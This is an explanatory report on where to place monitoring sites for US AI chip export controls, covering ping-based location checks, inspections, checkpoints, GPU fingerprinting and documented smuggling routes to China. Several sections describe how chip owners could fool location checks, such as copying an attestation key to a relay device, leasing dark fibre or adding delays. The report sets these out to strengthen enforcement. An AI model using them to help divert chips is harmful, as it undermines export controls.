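# Where to place monitoring sites for AI chip export controls: trade routes, network distance and tampering by host states

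## What is being monitored, and what kinds of monitoring site are there?

AI chip export controls are rules that determine which foreign buyers may obtain the high-performance processors used to train and run artificial intelligence models. The American rules matter most, because US companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most of the AI chips sold abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules, and has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. Enforcement depends on knowing where chips are after export. Every method of locating them requires a monitoring site, which is a fixed place such as a server that exchanges messages with a chip, an office from which inspectors travel, or a freight depot where officials open crates.

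### What the controls forbid

Selling an AI chip abroad is often legal, but for certain destinations and customers the seller first needs a licence from BIS. In the most sensitive cases, BIS presumes it will refuse. The requirement applies to the first export, any later shipment from one foreign country to another, and any transfer within a single country, so it still applies each time the chip is resold. Diversion means moving an exported chip to a place or user that its export was not authorised for.

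The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and sets the current requirements. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the destinations that require a licence. These include three existing groups of countries, one of which is made up of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence, provided the exporter reports the transaction.

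Other parts of the rules depend on who the customer is. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it plans to install them. Since November, these companies have also faced limits on renting computing power remotely. Chips bound for any data centre now need a licence if the centre supplies such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's calculating power. The rule doesn't convert this threshold into a number of chips, but it equals about 570 chips rated at 21,000 units each.

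An earlier BIS rule, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), set that ceiling of 21,000 for a class of chips that includes Nvidia's H200. For chips below the ceiling, BIS agreed to consider licences to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, so some advanced chips can be exported there with a licence.

Restricted territory means the places where the rule being enforced forbids a given chip to be. It varies with the chip, its owner and the date. An American cloud company can install a new chip in Kuala Lumpur today without a licence, while a Malaysian firm buying the same model for the same building needs one. Location is a large part of what a regulator must check, but the regulator must also compare it with a record of what BIS authorised to tell whether the chip is allowed there.

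### How a chip drops out of view

A chip may be sold several times between its designer and the organisation that uses it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the usual channels. Some customers buy directly from a designer such as Nvidia, and others buy complete machines from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. Many more buy through distributors and resellers. There are only a few large distributors, and they seldom sell to end users. They mostly supply resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world. BIS knows the handful of companies at the start of the chain well, but it may never have heard of many of the resellers and users at the end.

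The factories that make American companies' chips are also abroad, which makes it much harder for US officers to notice a diversion or step in, according to Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). A chip can go from factory to server builder to customer without crossing the US border.

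Legal responsibility weakens along the supply chain. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does with the goods unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. But warning signs in a transaction create a duty to ask questions, and an exporter may not protect itself by deliberately staying ignorant. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but to prove a case against one, investigators may need its company records and perhaps a visit to its premises, and both are difficult without the local government's cooperation.

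BIS can learn from licence applications and export filings how many chips went to a customer in total, but not how many are there now. The general record-keeping rules do not oblige a customer to keep an inventory, though BIS does require inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres in its validated end user programme. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export.

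According to Feldgoise, BIS does have trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, voluntary confessions by companies, and end-use checks, which are visits by officials to confirm that an exported item is in the right place and with the right party. These have led to a series of indictments, but they have not stopped smuggling. Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes the problem to BIS having very limited resources to oversee a supply chain that runs through many countries and companies. Adding monitoring sites is one way to improve this oversight, and the available kinds work at different points in a chip's life.

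### Landmark servers

A landmark server, or landmark, is a trusted computer at a known location that sends a message to a chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is close by. A slow reply shows much less, since the delay might come from distance, an indirect route through the network, or an owner who is stalling. This method, called ping-based location verification, grew out of efforts to check where cloud companies store their customers' data. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examined how regulators could use it for export controls.

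The timing is worthless if another machine can answer in the chip's place. Attestation addresses this with a cryptographic proof, made with a key held in hardware, of which device is replying or what software it runs. The landmark sends a fresh challenge, the chip signs its answer, and the landmark checks the signature before trusting the time. As IAPS acknowledges, this works only if the owner cannot extract the key. The necessary hardware is probably already in place, since IAPS judged that the security modules in existing Nvidia and AMD chips could do the job after an update to their built-in software. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has since worked on Nvidia's H100 chips and that Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly to appear first on its Blackwell generation.

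A landmark can time a chip only if the chip has power, a network connection and the right software, so it cannot time one in a crate or on a warehouse shelf. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that the method would miss any diversion in transit while it was happening. It could detect the chip later, once the new owner plugged it in, but only if the chip then responded.

A chip that has never responded may be a spare in storage, or it may be running in Shenzhen behind a firewall. To follow up, the regulator needs a chip registry, a record of each chip's identity, owner and declared location. BIS could then list the chips that should have responded by now and ask their owners why they had not. IAPS also suggests watching for sudden changes in a chip's usual response time, which may mean someone has moved it, although rerouted internet traffic can produce the same effect. Even a prompt response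 from the right city doesn't show who is renting the chip remotely, which the rules have also covered since November.

### Bases for in-person inspection

Inspectors can examine a chip whether or not it is running. They visit the data centre, read serial numbers, and compare what they find with the owner's inventory and the figures reported to BIS. Here the monitoring site is the inspectors' base, such as an embassy or a regional office, and its location determines how many data centres they can reach and how quickly.

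Chips can also be sent to inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick chips at random from a registry and require their owners to send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within perhaps 24 to 48 hours. If the deadline is short enough, a chip that arrives on time was probably in the country when the request went out. They rate the method as highly effective, but CSET's researchers judged inspection by post to be insufficiently secure.

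A visit covers one building on one day, and inspectors need an address. They also need to confirm that the chip in the rack is the one on the list, because serial numbers can be forged. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers as a first screen, then having the powered-on chip prove its identity by attestation. Other safeguards are less ready for use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists engraved identifiers and circuits that turn tiny manufacturing variations into a fingerprint, and treats the security and practicality of both as open questions.

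### Checkpoints in transit

A checkpoint is a place that chips pass through on the way to the customer, such as a customs post, freight hub, bonded warehouse or testing laboratory. Officials there can count and open crates of chips that no landmark could reach. They can also compare the goods with the carrier's tracking data and the air waybill, the document that accompanies air freight and lists its contents and the parties. A checkpoint provides no information about the chips after they leave.

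The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips created something close to a checkpoint. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each batch before the shipment can leave for China. The laboratory confirms how powerful the chips are but does not track them afterwards, so the test does not guard against diversion. Still, the rule shows that a government can make a sale conditional on the goods passing through a particular kind of place.

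Some monitoring devices travel with the cargo. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to be diverted to China. A tracker can follow a shipment past a checkpoint, but someone has to get access to the crate to hide it, and the authorities used trackers on selected shipments. Tracking every chip this closely would be harder. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies used to have employees accompany a production run from the factory to its destination and account for every sealed crate, which was expensive and open to abuse even before there were millions of chips to track.

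A chip is hard to monitor between the last checkpoint and the first time it is switched on. A server in a reseller's warehouse, which may well be for sale, has already cleared customs but cannot respond to a landmark until it is switched on, and inspectors will not visit unless someone has given them the address.

### Why satellites do not solve the problem

A GPS receiver in each chip would need no landmarks and could be accurate to about three metres in good conditions, compared with between ten and a thousand kilometres for ping-based methods. But the receiver would work out its position from radio signals that anyone nearby can imitate. IAPS cites a demonstration in which researchers built a working spoofing device for about $200. Metal and radio interference also make the signals hard to receive in the data centres where these chips run. Receivers that resist spoofing exist, but they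 tend to need extra antennas or sensors, for which an AI chip has little room, and encrypted satellite signals are largely reserved for armed forces.

CSET's researchers reached a similar view in a different way, by asking whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They found that only physical inspection and ping-based verification currently met all four criteria. Regulators who accept that judgement exchange a system that works almost anywhere outdoors for systems that work only near the right places.

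### The siting question

A 2024 IAPS report called for a deployment map, a layout that uses as few landmarks as possible while still giving regulators useful information, but left a precise solution out of scope. It said the number and location of landmarks would have to depend on who is currently barred from buying advanced chips, "international traffic patterns and trends", security, and the cost of the programme. The same considerations apply, with some adjustment, to inspection bases and checkpoints.

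Determining who is barred has become harder since then. IAPS distinguished between showing that a chip is not in a restricted country and showing where it is, and thought the first much easier. The easier test may be enough for a chip in Tokyo that must stay out of China. It is no longer enough for a chip licensed to a data centre in Singapore, because since November a move to Malaysia can also be a violation. IAPS gives the distance from Singapore to Kuala Lumpur as about 300 kilometres, well within the margin of error of many ping-based methods.

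Security affects where to place sites because every site outside the United States stands in another country, its host state, whose laws apply to the building and whose officials may be able to reach the equipment or cables. Landmarks are most informative close to restricted territory, but IAPS warned that a hostile government could also reach them most easily there. Cost limits both the number of sites and how well they can be protected. Support in Congress for the proposed Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on exported chips, has made these choices more pressing.

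"Traffic" can mean data or cargo. IAPS probably meant data, since it says elsewhere in the report that the map would need revision as "global communication patterns" change. But chips travel as cargo before they send any data, and goods and data may take different routes. Measurements that IAPS quotes show that network delay can be a poor guide to distance. A message took about 356 milliseconds to go from Seoul to Shanghai and back, and about 349 to Bratislava and back, although Bratislava is about nine times farther away. These delays would not appear on a map of smuggling routes, just as resellers that ship to shell companies would not appear on a map of cables.

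Trade routes suggest which countries to watch, and so where inspectors and checkpoints might be useful, while data routes suggest which buildings in or near those countries could host landmarks. A landmark for Malaysian data centres should be wherever their messages arrive with the least delay, preferably in a data centre with a direct fibre connection and few routers in between, and that building could be across the border in Singapore.

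## How near must a landmark server be to show that a chip is outside a restricted country?

A landmark can show that a chip is outside a restricted country only if the chip's reply arrives sooner than any reply from that country could. The farther the landmark is from the country's border, the more time the chip has to reply. A landmark a thousand kilometres away can accept fairly slow replies, but one just across the border needs replies faster than most networks can deliver.

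### Turning delay into distance

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. In a round trip of one millisecond, a signal can cover 200 km in total, so the chip that answered can be no more than 100 km away. Each further millisecond adds another 100 km. This gives the distance bound, the greatest distance from the landmark at which the chip could be:

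distance bound (km) = 100 × round-trip time (ms)

On a map, the bound is a circle centred on the landmark, and the chip is somewhere inside it. Radio and laser signals travel through air or space at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a regulator allowing for them has to multiply the round-trip time in milliseconds by 150 instead of 100 to get the circle's radius in kilometres.

The formula treats the whole delay as straight-line travel time. Some of the delay comes from queues in routers, indirect cable routes and signing the reply, so the chip is usually much closer than the bound suggests. This error is harmless here because it never makes a distant chip look near.

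Halving the round-trip time also gives a safe upper bound on distance, because the signal must cover at least the straight-line distance each way, however unevenly the delay is split. The bound holds even though delays often differ between the two directions of a connection, which Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot (2015) warn makes half the round trip a poor estimate of either one in *CPV*, a study of how websites could check their users' locations.

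The landmark should ping the chip several times and keep the fastest reply, since extra delay can only widen the circle. An unsigned technical outline that builds on the IAPS report suggests about 20 pings in a row.

### The time limit for a landmark

A reply shows that a chip is outside restricted territory when the maximum distance implied by the round-trip time is less than the distance from the landmark to the nearest restricted territory. The longest acceptable round-trip time in milliseconds is that distance in kilometres divided by 100, or by 150 if signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. IAPS recommends a hard limit of this kind. If the reply takes longer, the regulator cannot rule out that the chip is in restricted territory.

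The result depends on the landmark's distance from the restricted country's border, not the chip's, because the circle of possible chip locations is centred on the landmark. Timing from a landmark at the border therefore cannot rule out the restricted country, even if the chip is deep inside a permitted one.

The limits below are illustrative calculations from straight-line map distances, not published standards.

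| Landmark | Nearest place the chip may not be | Distance | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, if only China is off limits | Hainan | 1,980 km | 19.8 ms | 13.2 ms |
| Tokyo | Russia's Pacific coast | 950 km | 9.5 ms | 6.3 ms |
| Osaka | North Korea | 770 km | 7.7 ms | 5.1 ms |
| Taipei | Coast of Fujian, China | 170 km | 1.7 ms | 1.1 ms |
| Seoul | North Korea | 40 km | 0.4 ms | 0.3 ms |
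| Singapore, if Malaysia is off limits too | Johor | 20 km | 0.2 ms | 0.1 ms |

Singapore appears twice because the limit depends on which countries the rule excludes as well as on the location. If a chip in Singapore only has to stay out of China, a landmark there has almost 20 milliseconds to spare. If the chip's licence also excludes Malaysia, the limit falls to a fifth of a millisecond. A few routers or a slow signature could use that up, so timing alone will rarely show that the chip is outside Malaysia.

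How close the chip must be to its landmark depends on how fast real networks are. Abdou and colleagues cite a common approximation that internet traffic travels at four-ninths of the speed of light, or about 67 km for each millisecond of round-trip time. At that speed, an honest chip can meet the fibre limit only if its distance from the landmark is less than two-thirds of the landmark's distance from restricted territory, or less than four-ninths for the vacuum limit. A Tokyo landmark could then clear chips up to about 630 km away under the fibre limit or 420 km under the vacuum limit, and a Seoul landmark could clear chips up to about 27 km or 18 km away. Any processing time reduces these distances.

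The best place for a landmark is right beside the chips or, if that isn't possible, on the side away from the border. Suppose a data centre is 100 km from a restricted country. A landmark 50 km further inland is 150 km from the border. At typical internet speed, the chip's reply time shows that it is within 75 km of that landmark, and therefore outside the restricted country. A landmark 50 km nearer the border would get an equally fast reply and the same 75 km bound, but it is only 50 km from the restricted country, so the chip could be on either side of the border. Countries next to restricted territory need more landmarks because each one covers such a small area, but that doesn't justify placing them on the border.

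### Why "not there" is easier to prove than "there"

To locate a chip, a regulator needs its replies to several landmarks and a way to estimate the distance from each delay, not just the maximum distance. These estimates are unreliable. Abdou and colleagues mention an analysis of 19 million internet measurements which found that knowing the distance between two machines, their countries and part of their network addresses could reduce the error in predicting their delay to about 22 milliseconds. At fibre speed, 22 milliseconds of round-trip time corresponds to a distance of 2,200 km.

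Their own method picks three servers that surround a device's claimed location and compares the delays with one another, without using absolute distances, to judge whether the device is inside the triangle. In trials in the United States and Canada, it rejected 97% of false claims made from more than 200 km away. But the smallest area it could confirm was about the size of a circle with a radius of 400 km, which is too coarse to separate many neighbouring countries.

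An owner can also shift a chip's estimated position by deliberately slowing its replies to some landmarks but not others. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which added delay moved a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

To rule a country out, the regulator needs only one fast reply from the chip to one trustworthy landmark. Delaying replies can't fake this result, because a delay only enlarges the circle within which the chip could be. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes round-trip time as one-sided evidence for this reason.

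A slow reply therefore doesn't show whether a chip is inside or outside a restricted country. A chip in Tokyo on a badly routed connection may take as long to answer an Osaka landmark as a chip in Shanghai. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that regulators can assume a chip is in a restricted location when a measurement fails to exclude it. That assumption is a reasonable basis for questioning someone, but it would be unfair to punish them on that basis.

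The test works much like an alibi, and the owner has good reason to supply one. An honest owner whose chips keep exceeding the time limit can ask for a nearer landmark or pay for a more direct connection. If that fails, Avellar and Grunewald suggest video checks and then, for anomalies and high-risk exports, on-site inspections.

### Tokyo, Shanghai and a landmark in Osaka

IAPS tested the idea on two imaginary chips, using real network measurements. A Japanese company buys both, installs one in central Tokyo and resells the other to a restricted Chinese firm, which installs it in Shanghai. Tokyo has no landmark, so the nearest one to either chip is in Osaka.

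The Tokyo chip's signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way. At 200 km per millisecond, the chip is at most 933 km from the landmark server, and IAPS concluded that it could not plausibly be in China. The Shanghai chip's signal takes 24.24 milliseconds each way, so that chip could be up to 4,848 km away. A circle with that radius covers much of China, so the chip needs further investigation.

The Tokyo result is less robust than it looks. By map calculation, Osaka is about 770 km from North Korea, 910 km from Russia and 960 km from China at their nearest points.

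| Assumed signal speed | Radius around Osaka | North Korea | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre | 933 km | Inside | Just inside | Just outside |
| Vacuum | 1,400 km | Inside | Inside | Inside |

At fibre speed the circle misses China by less than 30 km, at a narrow strip near Hunchun that comes close to the Sea of Japan. A third of a millisecond more delay would have put that strip inside the circle. The circle also includes part of the Russian coast near the port of Nakhodka. IAPS acknowledges in a footnote that North Korea is inside, and argues that the country's poor internet connections make a reply within five milliseconds extremely unlikely. It does not mention Russia, whose connections are much better.

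If the signal is assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the Tokyo reply doesn't rule out any of the three countries. The circle of possible locations also reaches Shanghai, which is about 1,360 km from Osaka. A regulator using this stricter assumption would have to treat both the Tokyo chip and the Shanghai chip as unproven.

A better measurement could tighten the bound slightly. The delays came from the network-testing company WonderNetwork, whose *Global Ping Statistics* give the average of 30 pings, not the fastest. The reply might also have been quicker on another network. The *Global IP Network Service Level Agreement (SLA)* of the Japanese telecoms company NTT reports average delays within Japan of 7.3 to 7.6 milliseconds in early 2025, compared with 9.33 milliseconds in the example. If the delay between Tokyo and Osaka were that short, the bound would be 730 to 760 km,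 just short of North Korea. If the bound were calculated using the speed of light in a vacuum, it would still be at least 1,095 km and include parts of all three countries.

If the test assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, a server in Osaka has little margin for checking a chip in Tokyo, however good the network. Excluding North Korea requires a reply within 5.1 milliseconds, and light in a perfectly straight fibre would take 4 milliseconds to travel the 400 km each way. That leaves about one millisecond for bends in the cable, routers and the chip's signature.

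A landmark in Tokyo solves the problem. A one-millisecond reply from across the city puts the chip within 100 km of the landmark, or within 150 km if the signal travels at vacuum speed. The nearest restricted territory is about 950 km away, so even a six-millisecond reply would pass. Putting the landmark in the same city as the chips matters more here than refining the measurement.

### How slow networks create false alarms

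Data seldom takes the shortest route. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to a server in New York, about 7,500 km away. The message went through St Petersburg, Stockholm and Munich, then back through Stockholm to Helsinki, before crossing the Atlantic, and travelled 11,050 km in total.

Traffic also takes detours on the networks that large cloud companies run themselves. Microsoft published median round-trip times between its data-centre regions in 2024. Hong Kong to Osaka took 46 milliseconds, which gives a bound of 4,600 km for two cities about 2,490 km apart. Hong Kong to Singapore took 36 milliseconds, which gives a bound of 3,600 km for a true distance of about 2,580 km. Detours this large would use up the margin of most of the landmarks in the table of limits.

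Measurements on AI chips show how much a nearby landmark helps. Alpay and Alpay rented several Nvidia chips and used public measurement servers around the world to time replies from the machines that housed them. For one B200 chip, the nearest server got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which meant the chip was within 79 km of that server. For an older V100, the nearest reliable server was further away and the bound was 298 km. When they used a sparser set of servers to check a machine in Sofia, the tightest bound was 3,168 km, too loose to rule out Reykjavik.

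The B200's reply would have met the limit for a landmark in Taipei even at vacuum speed, but not the limit for one in Seoul. In the same test, another server recorded an impossibly fast reply, apparently because its registered location was wrong. The researchers could spot the mistake because the server's measurement conflicted with those from 168 other servers. A regulator that relies on a single landmark has no other measurements to check against, so it must be certain where the landmark is.

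These timings cover only the network. In a real check the chip must also sign its reply. According to the unsigned outline, most AI chips cannot communicate with a landmark themselves, so the server's ordinary processor has to pass the signed message along. Each millisecond of this processing adds 100 km to the bound. The landmark could subtract a fixed allowance for processing, but no more than the fastest possible machine would need. Otherwise an owner could speed up the processing and use the time saved to hide extra distance.

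After "a moderate amount of experimentation" with real ping times, IAPS guessed that a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum might leave more than half of compliant chips without proof that they are outside a restricted country. The report gives no data, so the figure could be well off. It would also depend heavily on where the landmarks were.

If the guess is roughly right, a failed test is weak evidence that a chip has been diverted. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that smugglers have diverted 200 chips out of 10,000, and all 200 fail. If half the remaining chips fail too, the regulator has 5,100 chips to follow up, and only about 4% of them are diverted. If better siting cuts the failure rate among chips that haven't been diverted to 5%, the list shrinks to 690, of which about 29% are diverted. Automatic penalties would therefore be a mistake until that failure rate is low. The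 unsigned outline likewise says that regulators should thoroughly validate the system before letting it slow down or disable chips.

The outline recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only when the suspicious readings persist. This deals with temporary congestion, but it doesn't help a chip whose traffic always takes a long detour, because that chip will fail every time. Fixing that requires a landmark on a more direct path or a different connection for the data centre.

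### Can regulators relax the limit?

Regulators could reduce false alarms by assuming a more realistic signal speed. The unsigned outline proposes that landmarks ping one another, plot delay against distance, and fit a curve that about 95% of the results fall below. This curve would replace the fixed rate of 100 km per millisecond. In the Osaka example, a rate of 67 km per millisecond would shrink the Tokyo chip's circle to about 620 km and exclude all three restricted countries.

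But a chip's owner can beat a typical speed by leasing dark fibre, which is spare cable reserved for one customer's traffic. IAPS estimates the cost at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. If the limit assumed a speed of 67 km per millisecond, a reply reaching a server in Osaka within about 14 milliseconds would count as showing that the chip was outside China. A direct fibre from the nearest Chinese territory could in principle return a reply in under 10 milliseconds, so this limit would clear a chip in China that used such a line.

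Dark fibre cannot beat the fibre limit, which already assumes a perfectly straight cable with no other delays. To beat it, an owner would need a signal that travels faster than light does in glass, such as a radio or laser link. IAPS thinks a determined adversary could do this with a great deal of effort, but notes that switching between fibre and another medium adds delay.

Short distances make such tricks harder. In a round trip through a satellite 500 km overhead, a signal climbs and descends twice. It travels at least 2,000 km, which takes about 6.7 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum. By this calculation, no satellite at that height could help a distant chip meet the limit for a landmark in Taipei or Seoul. The owner would need a fast, nearly straight link over land or sea to somewhere near the landmark.

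A regulator could therefore choose which speed to assume based on who owns the chips. The fibre limit should be enough for a commercial data centre with no access to special links, but the vacuum limit is safer where a government might be helping to hide the chips. If the landmark is in the same city as the chips, and the city is not too close to the border, a regulator may be able to use the vacuum limit for every owner without many false alarms. This all assumes that nobody has falsified the landmark's timings.

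### Is the right chip answering?

A fast reply shows that some machine is near the landmark, but it could be the wrong machine. Attestation guards against this, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who read the chip's private key could copy it to another device. The owner could then leave that device in Tokyo to answer the landmark and run the real chip in Shanghai. Without the copied key, forwarding each challenge from Tokyo to Shanghai would not work because the extra distance would delay the reply.

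Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, argue that existing keys may not be safe enough. Nvidia keeps them in its Confidential Computing security system, which isn't designed to withstand advanced physical attacks. An attacker with access to the chip might extract the key with a focused ion beam or a laser microscope. Tee and Happel propose identifying graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip Nvidia makes, by their physical quirks instead.

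Chips of the same model are never perfectly identical. In *DRAWNAPART*, Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022) used these small differences to tell apart GPUs with the same specifications through a web browser. Their program gave small drawing tasks to different parts of the GPU and measured slight variations in speed.

Tee and Happel's method runs many small programs at once across the GPU, each of which reads and increases a shared counter. The order in which they reach the counter varies from chip to chip and serves as the fingerprint. A random number called a seed determines which programs take part and how long each one waits, so the same chip produces a different fingerprint for every seed.

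Before a chip is sold, the regulator or manufacturer would run the test with many seeds and store the resulting fingerprints. Later, a landmark would send the chip one of those seeds, time the reply, and compare the fingerprint it returns with the stored one. The landmark would use each seed only once, so that an owner could not record an answer and replay it after moving the chip.

They tried this on 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips, running the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds. Eight of the ten runs served as the stored record and the other two as later checks. A single check matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two checks raised accuracy to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

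This result is promising, but the trial was small. Picking the right chip out of 24 is much easier than ruling out a chance match among hundreds of thousands, and Tee and Happel expect that a larger population would need more fingerprints per chip. They have not yet established whether fingerprints survive shipping, restarts, ageing and temperature changes, or whether an attacker could simulate a chip well enough to forge its responses.

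Registering a chip for five years of weekly checks by a regulator would also take roughly 100 minutes of testing before sale. The chip would need 260 seeds, with eight runs per seed, as in the trial, and about 2.9 seconds per run.

The 2.9-second run time is a bigger problem for location checks. If it varies by 1%, the uncertainty is 29 milliseconds, which adds 2,900 km to the distance bound. Tee and Happel recognise that an owner could hide a chip's move in this variation, or gain time by overclocking the chip (running it faster than its rated speed). They do not report how much the run time varied in their trial.

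If a regulator used a fast signed ping to check location and a separate, occasional fingerprint to check identity, an attacker with a copied key could defeat both checks, even though the fingerprint is meant to stop that attacker. A device in Tokyo with the copied key could answer the pings itself and forward the fingerprint requests to the real chip in Shanghai. With the delays in the Osaka example, the detour would add around 50 milliseconds to a task that takes almost three seconds.

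Alpay and Alpay's system has a similar gap. They combine a GPU fingerprint and network timings in one certificate and argue that this defeats relays. In their experiments, however, the timed replies came from the host machine's network connection, and the GPU produced its fingerprint in a separate measurement. Putting both in one certificate does not prove that they came from the same building. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for locating chips over mobile networks, makes the general point that a fingerprint identifies the chip that is answering but not its location.

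A timed location check will depend on the secrecy of the chip's key until the chip can produce its fingerprint during the timed exchange. The fingerprint test would have to either finish within a fraction of a millisecond or have a run time steady enough for the landmark to subtract safely. For a 2.9-second test, keeping the error below 100 km would mean holding the run time steady to about 0.03%, even if the owner tried to speed it up.

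## Which countries do diverted chips pass through, and what does that say about where to look?

Most documented routes for diverted chips cross Southeast Asia on the way to China, and Malaysia appears in them more often than any other country. These routes are more useful for deciding where inspectors should look than for placing landmarks, because a chip in transit can't respond to a landmark. The routes also shift, partly because the US government keeps changing which countries and companies need a licence.

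### Who is restricted now

A sale can need a licence because of where the chip is going, which company is buying it, or where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters.

China is the most important destination, and US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of it, as Morrison Foerster notes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China, covers only chips exported from the United States. If the same model arrives from a third country or changes hands inside China, BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence. A legal H200 in Shenzhen can therefore differ from an illegal one only in its paperwork.

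The January rule also caps each product's shipments to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that the policy would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s.

BIS restricts some companies by name through its Entity List. In September 2025 it extended those restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but it then suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Unless BIS has renewed the suspension, exporters must now check who owns a buyer as well as whether the buyer is listed.

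Ownership already affects export licensing for companies with Chinese parents. BIS would review a Beijing company's application for H200s case by case if the chips were to be installed in China, but would apply a presumption of denial if they were for the company's data centre in Tokyo. Such buyers can be hard to recognise. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), a newsletter review of press coverage, lists a CBS News report that two Californian companies buying Nvidia's most advanced chips were Chinese-owned.

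Location checks help enforce only the rules about destinations. A landmark can show that a chip is in Tokyo, but not whether its owner's parent company is in Beijing.

### How a change to the list moves the border

Johor, at the southern tip of Malaysia, is a fast-growing hub for data centres. Until November, the nearest country off limits to a chip there was hundreds of kilometres away. Then BIS added Singapore, which is about 50 km across, to the places that need a licence. For a chip licensed only for Johor, the nearest restricted country is now just across the strait, so timing alone is about as weak there as it is in Singapore.

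Because of the exemption for American companies, a US cloud company could move a rack from Johor to Singapore without a licence, but a Malaysian firm with a rack in the same building would need one.

Controls on a country can also loosen. In July, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates out of two groups of countries under tighter controls and into a more favoured one. The Emirati government and approved companies can now receive advanced chips without a licence. Because those chips are now allowed in Dubai, the regulator needs to check whether they have left. The Iranian mainland is about 150 km away by map calculation, so to rule out that a chip is there, a landmark in Dubai could accept only replies that arrive within 1.5 milliseconds, assuming signals travel at fibre speed, or 1 millisecond, assuming vacuum speed.

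More changes are likely. Under the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, which could face consequences including new licence requirements and import restrictions. The Secretary of Commerce can also add countries to the five already named. A siting plan should therefore include time limits for borders that could plausibly become restricted as well as those that already are. This uncertainty is another reason to place landmarks beside the data centres.

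### Routes in court cases and press reports

The usual route starts in Taiwan, where finished chips leave the factory. A server builder or distributor then sells the hardware to a company in a country where the purchase is legal. Tang and Tran explain that H200s for China would ship there directly from Taiwan, but the January rule sends them through an American testing laboratory first.

Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that a shell company or distributor, often in Malaysia, next relabels the chips and re-exports them to China, and the shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. Transformer also cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips to China over three months, after brief stops in Southeast Asian ports.

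Court cases give more detail. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reviews four US prosecutions involving eleven people. The largest case involves Super Micro servers. The table lists the other three, a case in Singapore that Transformer mentions, and a route to Russia that Bloomberg uncovered and AI Frontiers summarises.

| Case | First buyer or shipper | Known stops | Destination | Amount | Basis |
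|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa | Janford Realtor, Florida | Malaysia, Thailand | China | 400 A100s; agents stopped 50 H200s | US charges |
| Houston | Hao Global, Texas | Not specified | China | $160 million, including attempted exports | Guilty pleas |
| Los Angeles | Earthmade Computer, California | Kuala Lumpur | China | $300 million | US charges |
| Singapore | Three men | Singapore | Reportedly China | Not specified | Fraud charges in Singapore |
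| India | A pharmaceutical company | India | Russia | Over 8,000 chips, $300 million | Press report |

The US Justice Department announced in December 2025 that Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty. The other entries rest on charges or reporting, so a court might still reject some of the details. Dennis puts the four American cases at roughly $974 million, but that sum adds the value of hardware in three cases to the $3.89 million in wire payments that the Tampa group received.

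Hsu's shipments were labelled "adapter modules" and "computer servers". An official who read only the documents would have seen nothing unusual, so a checkpoint on such a route needs people who can open crates and recognise an AI chip.

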